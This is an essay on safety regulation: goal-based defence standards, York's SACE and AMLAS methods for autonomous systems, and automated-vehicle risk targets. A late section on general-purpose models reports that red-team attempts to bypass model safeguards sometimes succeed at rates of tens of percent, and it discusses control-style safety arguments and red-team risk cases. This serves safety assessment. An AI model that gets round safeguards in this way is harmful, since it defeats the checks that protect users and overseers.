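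### PrescriptionStan and GoalTopia

In *Goal-Based Safety Standards: Promises and Pitfalls* (2012), McDermid and Rae traced the disagreement over goal-based standards to two worldviews, which they called "PrescriptionStan" and "GoalTopia". Each is a set of assumptions and expectations that leads someone to prefer one form of regulation. McDermid and Rae asked whether this preference is purely subjective or whether evidence could favour one side, and looked for observable features of each world.

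Experience with 00-56 suggests that a goal-based standard depends on suppliers who can choose suitable methods and argue honestly for them, and on buyers who can recognise a bad argument and will reject it. The Chinook team's difficulties and the Nimrod safety case are signs that these conditions didn't always hold in British defence. A prescriptive standard depends less on the people who use it, but whoever writes it has to know in advance which methods will make an unfamiliar system safe. The published evidence for such judgements is poor, as the dispute over the Hercules software showed.

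After more than a decade of work on the subject, McDermid and Rae drew no definitive conclusion about which worldview is right. They suggested how someone might find the evidence, and described the benefits of goal-based regulation if its assumptions hold and the pitfalls if they don't. On their argument, the better standard depends partly on who will use it.

They also classed DO-178B as mostly goal-based, though it is usually contrasted with goal-based standards. Of the 66 objectives that apply at its top level, they counted only two as prescriptive. This puts them closer to Rushby, who called the document objectives-based, than to Brosgol and Comar, who called it prescriptive.

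If they are right, the Hercules figures are weak evidence against prescription, since even a clear failure would have been the failure of a mostly goal-based standard. DO-178B and 00-56 still differ, however, because only 00-56 requires the contractor to write a safety case for the particular system. McDermid's objection to development levels also still applies, since it concerns whether meeting more objectives reduces risk, whatever kind they are.

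### The return of 00-55

Jolliffe wrote in 2014 that the software guidance expected from 00-56 had "proved elusive", despite several attempts to provide it. The obsolete 00-55 remained one of the most frequently downloaded defence standards. The ministry wanted clarity and consistency when it bought safety-related software, so it decided to reissue 00-55.

This looks like a defeat for the goal-based approach, but the new 00-55 was very different from the old one. DE&S lists five objectives, which apply to "programmable elements", a term that covers software and programmable hardware:

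1. Define safety requirements that address the element's contribution to hazards.
2. Maintain those requirements as engineers break them down into more detailed ones.
3. Demonstrate that the element satisfies them.
4. Identify and mitigate failures from unintended behaviour that emerges during development.
5. Establish confidence in the other four objectives in proportion to the element's contribution to risk.

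They correspond to York's "4+1" principles, where confidence is the "+1". York describes these as the basis of both 00-55 and 00-56. The ministry had therefore brought back a separate software standard, but based it on ideas from McDermid's research group.

The new 00-55 relies on existing standards for the detail, though. A contractor chooses one and shows that it satisfies the objectives. The bulletin gives DO-178, IEC 61508 and DO-254, which covers electronic hardware on aircraft, as examples, and mentions guidance on risks specific to military use. The Military Aviation Authority took a similar approach in its notice, MAA (2015), which proposed accepting DO-178C for safety-related aircraft software when a robust safety case and a structured safety assessment supported it.

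This arrangement addresses Jolliffe's complaint by giving suppliers something concrete to follow. It also implies that five goals and a safety case were not enough by themselves. Most suppliers can start from a familiar standard and use the safety case to explain why it suits the system and what else the system needs.

### What 00-56 requires now

The current edition is Issue 8, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023). It requires contractors to operate a safety management system and agree a safety management plan with the ministry. The plan must state which safety activities they will carry out, who will do them and when, and what methods and tools they will use. Contractors' safety cases support the ministry's own cases for acquiring and operating the equipment.

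Contractors may use civil or other open standards, and the ministry encourages this where possible. They have to show that the chosen standard is appropriate, compare it with 00-56 and resolve any differences. If it does not meet all of 00-56's safety requirements, they must add their own to cover the rest.

Issue 8 also defines the contractor's responsibilities more carefully than Issue 4 did. The contract specifies what the contractor will supply and how far its safety analysis must extend. A supplier that can't see how the forces will use its product may only have to provide information to the people who manage the risk in service. This largely answers the firms' objection.

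The ministry's main change of wording was to replace "should" with "shall" throughout, "to avoid commercial ambiguity". A "shall" is binding unless the ministry and the contractor agree to tailor the requirement to the project. This doesn't make the standard prescriptive, because a binding requirement can specify an outcome and leave the method open. But it reflects the pressure that contracts put on a goal-based standard, since both sides need to know what the supplier has promised to deliver.

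Issue 8 encourages a good safety culture but doesn't require one, because the ministry considers that a contract can't enforce it. A note on novel technologies warns that contractors may need to borrow emerging standards from other fields, even where these don't fully address the requirements of 00-56.

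## McDermid's proposals for AI and autonomous systems

Committees have far less experience to draw on when prescribing methods for machine learning than for conventional software, which has decades of practice behind it. Many established methods also depend on features that learned software lacks. In *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024), McDermid, Calinescu and eight of their colleagues at York set out how developers could build safety cases for systems that make decisions without human control.

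### Why machine learning strains existing standards

Engineers normally specify what a program has to do and then check the code against the specification. With machine learning, developers train a system on examples of a task and then use it on new data, so a system that detects pedestrians, for example, is never given a complete definition of a pedestrian. A test criterion such as MC/DC (modified condition/decision coverage) is also little help, because it applies to conditions that programmers wrote in the code, whereas a neural network's behaviour depends on numbers set during training.

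Even the task of driving is only partly defined. A person driving from York to London fills in the details on the way, using an understanding of the world that an automated vehicle doesn't have. In *Closing the gaps*, a report on regulating automated driving, Burton and McDermid (2023) use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification covers.

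Uncontrolled surroundings make this problem worse. London's Docklands Light Railway is autonomous and has a good safety record, but barriers keep people off the tracks and a signalling system controls the traffic. Nobody can list in advance everything a car might meet on a city street.

McDermid and colleagues don't think this overturns safety engineering. Engineers still have to look for any single failure that could cause an accident, for instance. But they need extra methods for the parts of the problem the old ones don't cover.

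### SACE and AMLAS

York published two guidance documents for this purpose. SACE (2022) covers the safety of a whole autonomous system in a complex environment, and AMLAS (2021) covers its machine-learning components. SACE has eight phases, which developers repeat as the design changes:

| SACE phase | What the developer must establish |
|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | What the system will do and where, and that this description is right |
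| 2. Hazardous scenarios | The situations in which it could do harm, and that the list is sufficient |
| 3. Safe operating concept | How it stays safe normally, in difficult conditions such as a sudden rainstorm, and after failures such as lost communications |
| 4. Safety requirements | Requirements that put this concept into effect, some of them for the learned components |
| 5. Design | That the design meets the requirements, using AMLAS for learned components and conventional processes for the rest |
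| 6. Hazardous failures | What happens when components fail, including when the system misses or misidentifies an object |
| 7. Operation out of context | How it stays safe outside its intended conditions if a human can't reasonably take over |
| 8. Verification | That tests and simulations support the claims |

In the first phase, the developer describes the system's autonomous capabilities, models the domain in which it will operate and defines a set of operating scenarios. Two further reports have to show that the model and the scenarios are valid. The developer then uses all this to fill in an argument template in Goal Structuring Notation. One of the argument's goals is that the model includes everything in the system's surroundings that could affect safety.

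The same machine can be dangerous in different ways in different settings. A humanoid robot in a care home may need limits on the force it uses, since it works close to frail people who move unpredictably. In a factory, the most important protection may be a way for maintenance staff to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach.

AMLAS has six stages. For a component that detects pedestrians, the developer would first define its role in the vehicle, then turn the vehicle's safety requirements into specific requirements for performance and robustness. The third stage covers the data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Next, the developer trains the model and shows that it meets the requirements. The developer then verifies the model on data not used in development, with realistic but difficult cases. Finally, the developer has to show that the results still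 hold on the hardware in the vehicle. As in SACE, the output of each stage goes into a safety argument.

### A new kind of prescription?

SACE and AMLAS have fixed stages and a long list of documents, like the kind of standard that McDermid criticised in 2001, but they prescribe questions and a form of argument rather than a type of model or a single figure for accuracy. The developer has to supply answers that suit the system. In this respect they resemble DO-178B, which McDermid and Rae considered mostly goal-based, but SACE and AMLAS also require the developer to write down the argument.

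This freedom leaves it unclear how much evidence is enough. McDermid and colleagues criticise generic autonomous-systems frameworks for generally lacking objective criteria for compliance, but concede that their own approach is "not precise about the level of evidence needed". York's 2009 guidance for defence software had the same weakness. McDermid and colleagues offer worked examples to help people interpret their approach, but these will become rules if regulators ask every applicant for whatever the last successful one supplied.

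York's contributors describe the role of templates differently. In the University of York's *How to achieve safe, trusted, and resilient autonomous systems* (2022), Simon Smith, an engineer at the technology company CACI and a fellow of York's autonomy programme, suggests that argument templates could help carry out the intent of standards and regulations. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object to a proposal to turn safety case arguments for advanced AI into "hard standards", because safety cases are supposed to change with the system and its setting. These positions are compatible only if developers remain free to depart from the template.

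McDermid still distrusts levels in his work on AI. Many standards assign vehicles a level based on how much of the driving they automate, but *The Safety of Autonomy* recommends analysing risk instead of relying on these levels. A car that shares control with its driver may be more dangerous than one with more automation, because people are bad at supervising a machine and taking over suddenly.

### Regulating automated driving

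Since at least 2019, McDermid has argued publicly for continuing checks on automated vehicles. In the University of York's *Expert Reaction* (2019), he welcomed the Law Commission's plans for a safety assurance scheme and said software updates and learning in service would require "a dynamic assurance method". He also called for extra driver training. The UK driving test assesses how people respond to threats while driving, but not whether they can monitor an automated car and take over in an emergency.

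He and Jack Stilgoe then contributed as experts to the UK government's *Responsible Innovation in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022), a report by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. It recommends that the company responsible for a vehicle define a "Safe and Ethical Operational Concept", a set of high-level principles for the vehicle's design and behaviour. The company would submit a safety case report to an authorisation authority, which would also audit how the company manages safety. After approval, a separate in-use regulator would review incidents and could order changes or, in severe cases, withdraw the authorisation. Significant software changes would need a new authorisation.

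The recommendations are the Centre's and may not match McDermid's views in every detail. The same caution applies to the *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), which the engineering company HORIBA MIRA wrote for the Department for Transport with York as a partner. It advised against prescriptive approval of low-speed automated vehicles because the technology was changing quickly and there was no standard method of assuring safety. It too proposed submitting a safety case report to the regulator.

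Burton and McDermid say more directly what a regulator can do when suitable standards don't exist. It can apply existing standards anyway, perhaps by restricting what the vehicle does or where it goes. It can accept other measures that achieve an equivalent level of safety, using standards that define outcomes and the kind of evidence and argument expected. Or it can prohibit systems that nobody can show to be as safe as existing standards require. They admit that prohibition may seem "draconian", but keep it as a last resort.

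So their version of goal-based regulation is demanding. They also want regulators to consider how hard the task is to specify and assure. A system that recognises speed limit signs and warns the driver is much easier to specify and assure than one that recognises pedestrians for a car driving itself through a city.

After a system is approved, Burton and McDermid want manufacturers, operators and regulators to keep checking whether the assumptions in its safety case still hold. More frequent interventions by human operators, for example, could be an early sign that conditions have changed. Regulators would also have to monitor their own rules and revise any that turn out not to work.

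The proposals cover only machine learning that performs specific tasks in a well-defined context. This is a large limitation for a method meant to cope with new technology, because it excludes artificial general intelligence and "end-to-end" systems, in which a single learned model might turn camera images directly into steering commands.

### What should the goal be?

For automated driving, the obvious goal to set in a goal-based standard is a maximum accident rate. Burton and McDermid discuss a target of 10⁻⁷ hazardous events per hour, or one every 10 million hours, which the EU and others have mentioned. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a vehicle would need to run for 10 million hours without such an event to have an even chance of running another 10 million without one. The first 10 million hours would take one vehicle about 1,140 years. A thousand vehicles driving day and night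 could complete them in about 14 months, provided that their software stayed the same throughout.

Burton and McDermid therefore leave this target to the in-use regulator, who would compare it with what happens on the road. If one manufacturer's vehicles exceed the target, the regulator works with that manufacturer to improve them. If every make has the same problem, the technical rules are probably at fault and the regulator should revise them. This is realistic about the limits of testing, but other road users bear some of the risk while the regulator finds out whether vehicles meet the target.

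In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a legal scholar, object to relying on a single figure for net risk. They noted that US roads had about one death per 74 million miles, while robotaxi companies were claiming perhaps one to three million miles each. Human drivers would average only 0.04 deaths over three million miles, so a company with no deaths had almost no evidence that its vehicles were safer. It would have needed about 220 million miles without a death to show this with 95% confidence. Robotaxis have now driven much further, which weakens the objection, although software updates still make it hard to combine miles driven on different versions.

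Their other objections apply whatever the mileage. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest, so a fair comparison has to match the conditions. It also has to match the vehicles. If a new car has automatic emergency braking and most cars on the road don't, it could beat the national average even if its computer drove worse than a human would in the same car.

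An average can also hide who gets hurt. Koopman and Widen imagine automated vehicles that halve road deaths, but kill only children getting on or off school buses. They propose that vehicles should meet six criteria together:

- be at least as safe as human drivers in comparable conditions
- avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people
- avoid driving negligently
- conform to the industry's safety standards
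- meet regulatory requirements on specific risks
- address ethical and equity concerns

Burton and McDermid accept part of this argument. They write that regulation should go beyond simple comparisons with existing accident rates, because people may find it ethically intolerable to replace human errors with systematic machine errors. The 2022 government report likewise found "no empirically verifiable answer" to how safe is safe enough, and predicted that a tolerable level of risk would emerge through carefully managed use.

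In *A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems*, Porter, Habli, McDermid and Kaas (2023) suggest a much broader goal. They use Goal Structuring Notation to argue that a particular use of AI is ethically acceptable, which they define to mean that nobody affected could reasonably object to it. Four principles support this top goal: the system should benefit people, do no unjustified harm, respect human autonomy, and distribute benefits and risks fairly. A fifth principle, transparency, applies to both the system and the argument.

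This addresses the school bus example, since the children's parents could reasonably object however many other lives the vehicles saved. Porter and colleagues want the people affected to help fill in and check the argument, which is a template for deliberation rather than a calculation. But the argument depends heavily on what counts as a reasonable objection. A regulator could check whether the developer consulted parents and would still have to decide which objections justify a refusal. The group illustrated the pattern with a hypothetical robo-taxi service and left tests on real cases for later.

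In a UK parliamentary debate in October 2025, reproduced by Westminster Brief, a speaker described the standard behind the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 as at least as safe as a "competent and careful driver", and said there were still questions about what this means. The Act also calls for a statement of safety principles. According to the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), ministers asked for evidence on this statement between June and September 2025, and in June 2026 the government was still setting out its next steps.

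The technology trade body techUK told the government that regulators should assess a vehicle's safety by examining the manufacturer's safety case rather than by using a statement of principles. This fits McDermid's approach well, and it also suits manufacturers, who would write the safety case.

### Can regulators judge the argument?

Smith thought it infeasible to set pass-or-fail tests for every aspect of a complex system's behaviour, so regulators would have to ask how well the system understands its surroundings and be able to challenge the answers. Many regulators can't yet do this. The National Engineering Policy Centre, a partnership of 43 engineering organisations, responded to the government's 2023 consultation with *Regulation of artificial intelligence (AI)*. The paper reported that regulators lacked understanding of AI and had to compete with industry for a small pool of skilled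 people, and that some didn't know which standards already existed.

Publishing safety cases would let outsiders help scrutinise them. The Centre supported the idea, but recognised that companies might leave out details to protect their intellectual property. The 2022 government report recommended publishing only summaries, which may reassure the public but wouldn't let an outside engineer check the reasoning.

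There is little evidence yet from approvals. McDermid and colleagues give three main examples of AMLAS in use: a satellite system that detects wildfires, an emergency braking system that protects pedestrians, and one that supports decisions about treating sepsis. The braking example is the most useful test of the guidance because none of AMLAS's developers took part. These projects show that engineers can use AMLAS to build a safety case, but McDermid and colleagues do not present any of the systems as having been approved by a regulator on that basis. There was even less experience with SACE.

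### General-purpose models

The York method begins with a system's intended use, which is difficult to define for a large language model that people can use for almost anything. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call the assessment of such a model "upstream" safety and the assessment of a particular application "downstream" safety. They think both are necessary, but that nobody can judge the risk of harm properly without knowing the context.

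Even simple components are hard to assess in isolation. One of the three had advised on an electric motor for cars that could drive a single wheel or a whole axle, in several combinations. Analysing every possible arrangement was harder than analysing one real car. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than the motor did.

AI companies mostly rely on testing finished models for dangerous capabilities and on "red teams", experts who try to make the models misbehave. McDermid and colleagues noted that attempts to get round a model's safeguards sometimes had success rates of tens of percent, whereas traditional safety targets might allow one unsafe failure in a million operations. They didn't conclude that the models were unacceptable, because that depends on the consequences of a failure.

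They were more critical of some proposed safety arguments. Clymer and colleagues had suggested four: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, safeguards prevent it from doing so, the model reliably behaves as intended, or a trustworthy AI adviser judges it safe. McDermid and colleagues questioned how strong the argument from inability can be when nobody fully understands the model. They found the last argument "highly questionable" because the adviser may share the model's weaknesses, especially if both were trained on the same data. The York group's 2002 rule about independent evidence also applies to this argument.

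They saw more promise in having a red team write a "risk case" against the developer's safety case and giving both to the regulator. Feakins and colleagues are less enthusiastic, pointing out that Britain's Ministry of Defence had considered and rejected risk cases, and that these were originally meant to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. Ibrahim Habli is an author of both papers, so this isn't a simple split between McDermid and the rest of York.

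Feakins and colleagues also criticise AI developers for arguing that a model is safe mainly because tests of the finished product found nothing wrong. They write that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, and that tests are only one part of the argument. This is in some tension with McDermid's earlier preference for product evidence over process evidence. Product evidence can be very strong for a program that engineers can analyse line by line, but the choice of training data and methods matters more to the safety case when nobody can analyse a model that way.

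McDermid, Jia and Habli propose connecting the two kinds of assessment. Tests of a general model could identify the typical ways it goes wrong, and engineers could then work out what each would mean in a particular application. For example, models are known to perform worse when conditions differ from their training data. If a car trained in France were to be used in Germany, engineers would ask whether German road signs differ in meaning or size, and whether the car would still detect them early enough.

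*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, by Habli, Hawkins, McDermid and four colleagues (2025), presents a "Balanced, Integrated and Grounded" safety argument. The overall safety case has separate parts for ethics, the whole system, AI models trained for a specific purpose and general-purpose models. In the University of York's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy announces world-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI*, McDermid described the argument as a step towards combining methods such as SACE and AMLAS into one approach for many industries.

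McDermid, Jia and Habli would divide regulation in a similar way. Because a maritime regulator understands shipping, it would assess a language model that plans ships' voyages. A national AI regulator would advise it on the model. The national regulator would also deal with direct uses of language models, such as election manipulation, and with failures that cross industries. If booking systems for trains, ships and aircraft all failed at once because they used the same model, no transport regulator could deal with the problem alone.
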